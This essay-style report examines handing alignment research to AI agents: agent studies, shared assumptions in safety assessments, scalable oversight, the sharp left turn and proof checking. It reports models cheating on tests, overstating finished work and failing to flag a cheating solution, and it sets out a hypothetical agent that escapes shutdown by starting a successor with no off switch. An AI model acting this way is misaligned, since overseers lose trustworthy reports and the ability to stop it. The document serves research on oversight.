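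The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled those of the original authors. Their judgement failed later, when they had to decide what the evidence showed and what to do next. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, objected that a few failed attempts could not support such a general conclusion.

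Both agents could submit their drafts to another AI system for review. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a better design, although both had more than half of their model budget left.

The AI reviewer noticed problems the agents could not solve, which is some support for the view that checking research is easier than producing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their reviewer can distinguish bad papers from good ones or would reject any paper.

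A repeat of the experiment on the table-data question used GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The new agent chose a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail at such research. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit something even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. The scores were so low that bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections. But stronger models could do better, and the team plans to test some.

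### Who did which part

The table divides each project into specification, doing the work and verification.

| Study | Specification | Doing the work | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | People chose the problem, the metric and the data | Agents | An automatic score, with people looking for shortcuts and testing methods on other tasks |
| Ten alignment failures | People chose the failures, the benchmarks and the limits on side effects | Agents | Automatic scores, unseen benchmarks and AI audits |
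| Open-ended questions | People chose the question; agents decided what would answer it | Agents | The original authors |

The agents succeeded when people had decided what would count as success. When the agents had to decide this themselves, they ran the experiments competently but drew poor conclusions. This pattern fits the idea that specification and judgement are the scarce parts of the research, but the studies also differ in other ways. For example, writing a paper good enough for a leading conference is a higher standard than beating a PGR of 0.23, and two of the tasks allowed agents to try hundreds of ideas with rapid feedback.

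A commenter on Carlsmith's essay anticipated such a difference, arguing that training an AI system mainly on experimental feedback would make it good at conceptual work only by luck. Developers would still have a commercial reason to train for conceptual work, because ordinary science depends on it. If they succeed, the difference could shrink quickly.

### Which levels the tasks represent

The ten failures mostly belong to levels 2 and 3 of Martin's scale, because people can see them in a model's behaviour and reduce them with better feedback. The deception benchmarks belong there too, despite their name, since they measure whether a small model contradicts itself under obvious pressure, not whether it has a hidden plan. The study is good evidence that delegation saves work at these levels. It does not show that delegation lowers the difficulty level, because human researchers already had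 techniques for these failures and the agents mainly refined them.

Weak-to-strong training is about the supervision problem at levels 4 and 5, but the experiment was easier than the real problem because the researchers had the correct answers. They needed those answers to find the ceiling used in calculating PGR. People overseeing a system that knows more than they do could measure PGR only on questions they could already answer. For the others they would have to extrapolate, as in Carlsmith's plan.

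Anthropic hopes that better methods of this kind could help train AARs for fuzzy tasks, such as choosing which research projects to pursue. That would be a case of delegation making level 5 easier. For this to work, the methods would have to carry over to new subjects and stronger models. So far, results have been good on mathematics and weaker on code, with no clear improvement in Anthropic's own training system.

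Sonnet's training of Opus resembles level 5 in that a weaker AI system helped to align a stronger one, but the evidence of success was mostly good behaviour in an audit, which isn't enough above level 3. The researchers did reject solutions that made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested. This helps against a model that behaves well only during tests, but a model that was already hiding something might still pass. The study therefore can't show that the method would work against scheming at level 6. Neither Anthropic study tested a model that was trying to resist correction, as systems at level 7 would.

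The open-ended questions don't belong to a particular level, but researchers at levels 4 to 8 would have to answer many like them. The experiment also bears on the condition for a useful delegate, A(r) ≤ h < A(s), where r is the capability needed for the research. Current models seem capable enough to improve a benchmark score, but open-ended research may require capability well above that of Opus 4.8. A delegate that capable might be harder to align.

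Slow experiments could become another obstacle at the intermediate levels. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about 30 minutes. Harder failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see them reliably. Alignment research could then advance more slowly than capabilities research, even if AARs did most of the work in both.

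### Whether theory matters less

These studies make it plausible that human insight is becoming less valuable for choosing training methods on well-measured problems. Agents outperformed experienced researchers' ideas within hours, and starting with those ideas did not help them. Wen and colleagues doubt that agents need "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas will work, if they can try enough different ones. They note that a theoretically elegant method may do worse than a simple one.

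The study provides little evidence about the value of conceptual theory, though, because it didn't test any. The 28 researchers had to propose training methods for a fixed set of benchmarks. Proposing a better definition of deception, or arguing that a benchmark measured the wrong thing, might have been a more important contribution than any training method, but would have received no score.

On another reading, the need for theory has shifted to choosing the metric. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Chen and colleagues. When a team of agents tried to improve only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three teams working on single jailbreak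 benchmarks had the same problem. Equally capable agents could therefore produce a general improvement or a useless one, depending on what people asked them to optimise.

The limits on side effects also mattered. In a week-long experiment with a larger model, the highest-scoring solution scored more than twice as high as the best one the researchers accepted, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The researchers had set a limit on refusals in advance because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer. Without that limit, the agents would have appeared to make much more progress while producing a less useful model.

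Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a better result in Petri audits. On deception, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking did as well as the winning one. The researchers checked only four methods for each of two failures, so they treat this as an open question. The later improvements may have been specific to the benchmarks, or the audit may have missed them.

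People could solve many of these problems without much theory. They need experience to know that safety training causes refusals, and diligence to find several good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible. AI systems may also take over some of the specification. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts with one example of unwanted behaviour, works out what other prompts might cause the same failure, builds its own training and test data, and retrains the model. It reduced sycophancy from 68% to 42% on an existing benchmark. People still had to decide what the model should do instead, such as changing its answer when a user's correction was right. Agents that build their own tests also have to make judgements that may be hard for people to check, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns.

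More benchmarks would not help if they all shared the same conceptual mistake. The agents working on deception tried to improve three scores, all from the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. Training the model to give the same answer in both situations is a natural way to improve such a score, but a model that told the same lie in both would count as honest. Like Wentworth's client, people who trusted the score would miss this, but they could notice it by thinking about how the score defines honesty, without running an experiment.

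The evidence that the theoretical work now lies in defining the metric is still indirect. Chen and colleagues varied the number of benchmarks, but not the definition behind them. A more direct test would give two teams of agents the same model and different definitions of lying, only one of which counted sincere role-play as a lie. Researchers could then compare the trained models on cases where the definitions disagree, and on cases that neither team had considered. If the models behaved alike, the choice of definition would matter little for training, but if they behaved differently, it would matter more as agents improved.

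## How honest AI research could still add up to a wrong safety judgement

Before deploying a new AI system, a laboratory has to combine all its research on that system into one judgement about whether it is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, argues that this judgement could be disastrously wrong even if none of the AI agents doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

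The paper describes AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. Many copies of agent N work with human researchers to align agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment (OSA), which is an estimate of

P(agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

the probability that the new agent is not scheming, given everything the research has found. The estimate should be calibrated, so that if people made many such estimates of 99%, about 99% of those agents would turn out not to be scheming. An OSA could be a formal argument, a risk report or simply one person's opinion.

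The plan starts with agent 0, which people have confirmed is not scheming, and people hand over more of the research at each step. If the probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys agent N+1, which then helps to assess agent N+2. Whenever the new agent will do alignment research, the OSA also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next agent.

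The paper is about a case in which this plan fails because the research contains serious errors that nobody notices, and the laboratory deploys a misaligned system believing it is safe. The condition for a useful delegate, A(r) ≤ h < A(s), could hold throughout, because people can align a delegate successfully and still draw the wrong conclusion from its work. The paper sets aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could be scheming and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align agent N+1, in which case people would know and could decide not to deploy it.

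### Judging what a result shows

The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which the paper takes from Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts agree on whether an attempt meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though people may still be good at judging it. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they could not state a rule for recognising one.

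Honest AI research could still lead to a wrong safety judgement because it includes fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Averaging the opinions of many reviewers reduces random mistakes but preserves a mistake that most of them share, and training an agent on their ratings teaches the agent to make it too.

One such task is deciding what a proxy shows about the property that matters. Suppose an agent builds a detector that recognises deception in 95% of the models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. The figure may be correct, but to use it in an OSA, someone has to judge whether the detector would work as well on deception in agent N+1. That judgement requires conceptual theory to explain what deceptive thinking is and why it should leave similar traces in both kinds of model. The lie detectors described earlier did much worse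 on models with hidden beliefs, which shows how such a judgement can go wrong.

Crisp tasks also contain fuzzy judgements. An agent that searches for misbehaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, invent situations that might provoke them, interpret what the model does and decide what to report. Early in automation, people would still make most of the important judgements. Later, agents might invent new metrics and whole lines of research, while people reviewed the results much as a funding body reviews the work it has paid for. A flaw in one of those metrics would then affect every later study that tried to improve scores on it.

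Scientists have often made mistakes of this kind. Most physicists in the 19th century believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. They gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists were able to correct their mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Researchers in fields whose claims are harder to test, such as psychology, have corrected their mistakes less reliably.

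Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on this kind of correction. In an April 2026 note, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe. If an OSA is too optimistic, the laboratory may discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system.

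### Ten favourable studies

The other hard task is combining many pieces of evidence. The paper describes ten hypothetical studies by agent N that each suggest agent N+1 is not scheming, but that may all depend on the same doubtful assumption. It gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how much a shared assumption could matter.

Suppose people start with even odds that agent N+1 is scheming. Each study has a 0.8 probability of a favourable result if the agent is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming, so each favourable result doubles the odds that the agent is safe. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

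Now suppose that all ten studies assume that an AI system's behaviour comes from a stable, human-like persona, so that a system that behaves honestly in tests will be honest elsewhere. There is a 10% chance that this is false. In that case, each study comes out favourable with probability 0.8 whether the agent is scheming or not, so the studies reveal nothing. The probability of ten favourable results is then

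- 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 if the agent is safe
- 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108 if it is scheming.

Since the starting odds were even, the chance of scheming is 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.107), or about 9%. This is more than 90 times the first estimate, even though none of the studies contains a mistake.

| Favourable studies | Chance of scheming, independent studies | Chance of scheming, shared assumption |
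|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

After the first ten studies, more of the same kind barely reduce the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. More accurate studies would not help much either. If a scheming agent passed each study with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, the chance of scheming after ten favourable results would still be about 9%.

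Examining the assumption would help much more. If researchers could reduce the doubt about it from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1.1%. If they instead split the ten studies into two groups of five that relied on unrelated assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being false, it would fall to about 1.6%. But they would first have to notice what the studies have in common. An experiment may be able to test the assumption once someone has stated it, so theory helps here mainly by finding it.

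Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others can't be found by comparing papers in pairs, because findings can be independent in pairs but dependent as a group. For example, if you toss two fair coins, you can record the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

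The connections between studies can also change suddenly. Many studies might reasonably assume that the agent can't manipulate its own training the way the imaginary chess system at level 7 does. If agent N+1 acquires that ability, all those studies become unreliable at once.

A laboratory could try to avoid the problem by asking an agent to select a few decisive papers. This would leave less evidence to combine, but the laboratory would have to trust the agent's selection. Engineers who write safety arguments for other technologies sometimes use Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on others. These would make the calculation above routine, but only for dependencies that somebody had included in the diagram.

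### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also share assumptions and misjudge proxies, and the same calculation would apply to ten studies by people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* accepts this, but gives five reasons to expect that errors in AI research will be harder to find:

1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
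2. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name.
3. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, so their studies are less independent than studies by different people.
4. Agents can produce far more research than people can. Reviewers may have to hurry, and connections between studies become harder to see.
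5. A method for aligning superintelligence may depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all.

Nobody has measured whether errors in AI alignment research escape reviewers more often than human errors do, so these arguments are untested. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, though under weaker pressure. Some of the differences between AI and human research might be manageable. A laboratory can use models from several companies to reduce the overlap between agents, and limit how much research it accepts. It can also repeat an agent's work from the same starting point with one instruction changed, which nobody can do with a human colleague.

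The first reason is harder to address, because more training on human approval could make the problem worse. An agent that got better at research would make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of the remaining ones might be persuasive. The number of undetected errors could rise or fall, depending on which effect was larger.

### Signs of the problem in current models

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described related behaviour in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks with little supervision. He found that the models exaggerated what they had done, left out problems and sometimes claimed to have finished when they hadn't. This happened most on tasks that a program could not easily check.

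In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran only the unchanged code. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it had not.

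In another case, several agents worked in parallel to improve a score, and Greenblatt asked a separate model to compare and merge their solutions. One solution was blatantly cheating, which made it appear much better than the others. The merging model did not point this out until he asked, when it immediately confirmed the cheating. By then, he had wasted time having the model merge and tune a solution that did not work.

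Greenblatt suspects that the models picked up bad habits because training had rewarded them for appearing successful on tasks that were hard to grade. This explanation fits the paper's concern about human approval. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work, and none of the behaviour he describes requires scheming.

Developers' own tests have found similar behaviour. When a coding task is impossible, a model can appear to succeed only by cheating or by misreporting the result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on such tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Greenblatt cites a cheating rate of about 20% for Claude Mythos Preview, even with clear instructions not to cheat. The tests and instructions differed,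 so these figures don't show which model is most honest.

Greenblatt's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He was also deliberately pushing the models close to their limits, and he often could not tell whether they lacked ability or effort. In the comments under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI lab employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to the post's overall tone but did not dispute its specific claims.

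More importantly, people eventually found all of these failures, so they are evidence that models can make poor work look good, but not of how often an error escapes every check. Greenblatt expects people to be reasonably able to notice if highly capable AI systems are producing a lot of poor research that looks good, though they may struggle to fix it. If he is right, a careful laboratory might know that its evidence was unreliable and refuse to make a confident assessment. The plan would then fail openly, which is much safer than the failure the paper describes. But Greenblatt also thinks AI companies are biased against noticing such problems.

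### An AI that does not try and an AI that errs

In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Wei Dai distinguished two problems with handing alignment research to AI. An AI system may not try very hard to do the research well, because it cares more about appearing to succeed. Or it may try hard and still make innocent mistakes, because it isn't good enough at difficult alignment problems.

Dai suggested that the innocent mistakes could be the more serious danger. People can notice a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks, and many already have. If developers solve that problem and their systems become honest and diligent in everything people can see, the systems might still answer hard alignment questions wrongly, with solutions that look right both to people and to the systems themselves.

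The difference affects which checks would work. Greenblatt could often discover an omission by asking, because the model had the relevant information and had left it out. An AI system that is sincerely wrong will repeat its mistake when asked. Wentworth pointed out that even a perfect lie detector would not help.

Greenblatt's forecasts make this situation seem plausible. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he had described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that it would almost completely disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and quick human checks achieve little. Judging what a proxy shows and assembling an OSA are tasks of this kind. People could therefore come to trust AI systems more because of improvements that don't extend to the work the safety judgement depends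 on.

### Why the proposed remedies are incomplete

If people can't reliably reward good judgement on these tasks, developers need another way to train it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers two and finds both incomplete.

Developers could train an agent on easier tasks and rely on its skills generalising to harder ones. Suppose they want an agent that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't grade those designs well, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can grade exactly. The agent might learn a lot about what makes models behave honestly. But if the tests measure something else, it could learn to predict their results perfectly without learning about honesty. To check whether its skill had carried over, people would have to judge the experiments it designed, which they can't do well.

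In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, gave 80,000 Hours an example from his time at DeepMind. His team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist statements, and then trained it to write poetry as well. It still avoided racism when answering questions, but would readily write racist poems. Sparrow dates from around 2022, and Irving accepted that better models may generalise better, but he thought developers were relying too much on such generalisation.

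The planted mistakes in Carlsmith's plan would help with this. A theory of generalisation could go further by predicting when a skill will carry over to tasks that people can't grade. Conceptual theory of this kind could make delegation safer, but it would have to be accurate for agents more capable than those the theorists had studied.

The alternative is to use scalable oversight to grade the hard tasks better. A debate between AI systems, for example, might reduce a large disagreement to one step that a person can check. Some of the smaller questions would still be fuzzy. A judge might have to decide how far results from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to agent N+1. Breaking up the problem helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows whether this is true of most alignment research.

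The parts of an OSA also have to be combined. They are probabilities, and how they combine depends on their correlations. Checking each part therefore doesn't guarantee a correct result, whereas the conclusion of a deductive argument is true if all the premises are true and every step is valid. In the earlier example, a judge could correctly approve all ten studies and still arrive at 0.1% instead of 9%. According to the paper, no existing method of scalable oversight handles this problem satisfactorily.

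Irving described a further obstacle, known as obfuscated arguments. In experiments at OpenAI, pairs of people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A debater could win by presenting a complicated argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say that the argument probably contained a mistake, but the opponent could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

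This weakens Christiano's hope that AI critics will show people flaws they would otherwise miss. The critic has to find the flaw first, and even the system that made the argument may be unable to locate it. Irving said that no one had a good solution and other forms of scalable oversight could have the same problem.

The paper proposes testing possible solutions on tasks with known answers, such as questions that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or research that other people finished after an agent's training data ended. It also proposes having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, with the score depending on how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer results to combine. But a condensed version that reproduced every conclusion would also reproduce any error caused by a shared assumption,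 so people would still have to look for such errors.

### Whether better checking could be enough

AI reviewers are likely to improve, and they already help. Greenblatt found that a separate copy of the model usually gave a mostly accurate account of another model's work. But reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and even then they sometimes believed an impressive report. They could also rate a dishonest attempt above an honest one that had achieved more. His combination of instructions and reviews solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, and he had to tailor it to the task.

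He also suspected that reviewers became less reliable when agents had already used similar reviews to guide their work. In effect, the agents had been optimising for the reviewer's approval. "Automation collapse" raises the same difficulty for any test that an AI system optimises against. Reviewers from a different family of models might have different weaknesses, but they could still share the research's assumptions.

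Another reply is to focus on failures that people can measure. The August 2026 study of ten alignment failures used objective benchmarks, so the agents' success did not depend on persuading anyone. This reply is strongest at levels 2 and 3, where good behaviour is still enough evidence of safety.

But an OSA has to include an estimate of the chance of scheming, which a benchmark may not reveal. Even if people measured many lesser failures accurately, they would still have to decide what the results implied about scheming.

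The most detailed response since May is *Sequent* (June 2026), in which Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced a new research organisation, since renamed Resolution. Two of the seven authors also wrote the May paper. *Sequent* repeats that automation may not work in time even if the AI systems aren't scheming, but the organisation still plans to automate much of its research. Its main proposal is to check automated work with both theory and experiment, because a false result would then have to pass two different kinds of test.

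This could work because, as in the calculation with two groups of studies, two kinds of evidence are much stronger than one if they can fail for different reasons. But that advantage disappears if a proof and an experiment both rely on the same mistaken definition of scheming. Irving and colleagues also acknowledge that their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof could not provide complete confidence.

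Experiments could at least measure how well people detect errors. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers AI work with planted flaws, without warning them, to see whether they noticed. If they missed simple flaws, they probably wouldn't find subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks the original version mostly doesn't work, but that a similar approach might. The May paper suggests having one team prompt an agent to hide errors throughout a collection of papers, and another team try to find them with AI help. This would show which review methods catch the most errors of the kinds people know how to plant.

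## Handing the theory itself to AI systems at the hardest levels

Carlsmith's plan begins with research that people can check by experiment and moves to conceptual theory later. At level 8 of Martin's scale, results from weaker systems would stop applying to stronger ones, so the experimental work would not prepare anyone for the theory. People would have to produce the theory themselves or delegate it to AI systems without being able to test the result.

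AI systems have recently become very good at proving theorems, which is one part of theory. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, many with proofs that a computer can check. How much this would help at level 8 depends on how much of the missing theory is proofs and how much is choosing the right definitions.

### Why experiments would not settle the question

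Suppose researchers at level 8 have two theories about a new training method. One is that the method makes a system honest at any level of capability. The other is that it does so only until the system can reliably predict which lies people will discover, which no existing system can do.

A laboratory trains 50 models with this method and finds them all honest. This result is equally likely under both theories, so it does not change the odds between them. Testing 5,000 models would not help either. A much more capable model would behave differently under the two theories, but if the second theory is true, that model would tell only the lies that people fail to discover.

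Experiments could still rule out theories that are wrong about existing systems. They might also show why the method works, and researchers could then ask whether the same reason would hold for a stronger system. But the answer would be a theoretical claim, which people would have to judge by argument or proof.

### The sharp left turn

Soares gave the best-known argument that the world is like this in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that AI systems will at some point start to work very well far beyond their training, including in areas that let them reshape the world as humans can and chimpanzees can't. He predicts that their alignment will not generalise along with their capabilities.

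His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced a general intelligence that also works for rocket science. But it did not make people care above all about having descendants, and many use contraception. One reason for the difference is that mistaken beliefs in any field lead to failures that expose them, as when a bridge designed using a false theory falls. A system whose goal differs from the one its developers intended gets no similar correction, because it can pursue the wrong goal successfully.

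In a follow-up post, Soares argued that most current research plans neglect this problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that AI systems can't solve this problem for people. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that people can't inspect a very capable system's output and tell whether the consequences will be good, and that no output they could fully check would be powerful enough to save the world. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argued that an AI system smart enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust with it, and that a weaker system might be safe but couldn't find the missing theory.

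In the earlier condition for a useful delegate, r was the capability needed to do the research. Let T be the capability at which the sharp left turn happens. A delegate can help only if

r < T.

Yudkowsky and Soares in effect believe that r is at least as high as T. Someone can reject their conclusion by arguing that there is no sudden turn, or that the research requires less capability than they think.

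Those who expect gradual change take the first position, since people could then correct each system before using it to help with the next. Some even argue that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. For example, a language model may be able to predict what people would think of a plan long before it could carry the plan out.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will learn by themselves. With close supervision, people have a chance to correct a system's goals as its capabilities grow. A system that learns by working autonomously for long periods gets plenty of feedback on whether its methods succeed, but much less on whether people would want the result. The review is mostly pessimistic, though it suggests some approaches that might work. The use of AI agents for long research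 projects, which would include automated alignment research, makes extensive autonomous learning more plausible.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* rejects one of the book's central arguments. Under his wider plan, developers would need enough control over an AI system's motivations and options to use its labour safely, but the system would not need to share all human values. A system that proves theorems on an isolated computer has few options, whatever its motivations. This suggests that r could be below T for some theoretical work, and mathematics offers a way to find out which work that is.

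### Mathematics as a test case

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

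On 6 October OpenAI published many more results from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was around 9%.

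*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples. Most of the rest were general proofs, which usually require a longer argument than a counterexample does.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worried mainly about the proofs that no computer had checked.

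These were more than half of the total. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported formal proofs for 127 of the 372 results, about a third, when the results came out. OpenAI's repository has formal proofs for about 42% of the main results. The company had promised to add more, which may explain the difference.

Further results on 26 October included a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof holds up, an AI system has found a mistake in an assumption that most computer scientists had long shared, which is what people would want from a delegate assembling a safety assessment. But this assumption already had a name and a precise statement, while the shared assumptions that could ruin a safety assessment may be ones that nobody has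 written down.

AI systems have also become much better at translating existing proofs into a form that computers can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta published a paper in May 2026 claiming to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but it was full of errors. In September, a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same work in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. It reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 of the published papers.

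These results are evidence against a simple version of Yudkowsky's argument. An AI system has done theoretical work that the best human experts had failed to do, and people can use its proofs without trusting it because the proofs have been checked. If no sharp left turn has happened yet, this kind of work requires less capability than T.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that alignment theory differs from proving a theorem about fluids, which a system can do without understanding people. To develop a theory of how AI systems acquire goals, a system would have to reason about deception, oversight and its own training, subjects it would also need to understand to escape control. The reply seems right about some alignment theory, but not about proving a theorem whose terms people have already defined.

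### What a proof assistant checks

OpenAI wrote its formal proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In Lean, an author states definitions and a theorem, then breaks the argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, even if the author was a careless mathematician or a scheming AI system.

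A correct Lean proof does not guarantee that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example, the theorem that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1.

They wrote a false proof based on the claim that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is false because the product is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to turn the argument into a Lean proof. It returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had confirmed the theorem, but not the argument they had submitted.

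The three mathematicians found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. A lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of its input than of its output, while the closest result in the Lean code uses five. The code therefore proves a weaker statement, by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

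People who only want to know whether a theorem is true can ignore this difference. But researchers at level 8 would also want to use the argument, for instance to see whether it still works for a system built differently. They might then rely on a step in the written version that nobody had checked.

A more serious problem arises if the formal theorem differs from the one people had in mind. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), a workshop paper, proposes a way to look for such mismatches. An AI system generates claims that should follow from the ordinary-language statement or imply it. The method then tests whether the formal version has the same logical relations to these claims.

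On 2,183 pairs of statements, some with deliberately introduced mistakes, the method caught 89.6% of the mistaken translations and wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones. An AI judge that compared the statements directly caught 63.3%. If each test claim has a probability α of exposing a mistake, then

k ≥ ln(1/δ) / α

test claims are enough to reduce the chance of missing it to δ. For the kind of mistake that was hardest to detect, Mohammad and Sheikh estimated α at 0.31, so 15 claims should reduce the chance to 1%. The formula also has a less encouraging consequence. If the system never generates a claim that would expose the mistake, α is zero, and no number of claims is enough.

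Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical texts faithfully in every case, and that the task is harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often AI systems will make mistakes on ordinary theorems. The success with Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that reliable translation is often possible when experts agree on what the text means.

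### A proof that an agent keeps its off switch

Alignment theorists have a further problem, because the ordinary-language statement may itself fail to capture what people want. Suppose an AI system designs an agent and proves that it will never disable its own off switch. Let S(n) mean that the agent's off switch works after it has taken n actions. The theorem is

if S(0), then S(n) for every n,

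whatever the agent observes and whatever task its operators give it. Lean accepts the proof. Experts compare the formal statement with the sentence "the agent never disables its own off switch" and agree that they match.

The laboratory then runs the agent, which decides that it could finish its task more reliably if nobody interrupted it. It writes a second agent with the same goal and no off switch, and starts it on another computer. The first agent's switch still works, but when the operators press it, the second agent keeps running.

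The proof is correct, but its definition of safety covers only one agent's switch, and people wanted to be able to stop whatever the agent had set in motion. The laboratory could try a broader definition, but the table shows how the same problem could recur.

| Definition of safety | What an agent could still do |
|---|---|
| The agent's own off switch always works | Build a successor without one |
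| Every system the agent builds has a working off switch | Persuade a person to build one without a switch |
| Every system that exists because of the agent's actions has a working off switch | Persuade its operators never to use the switches |
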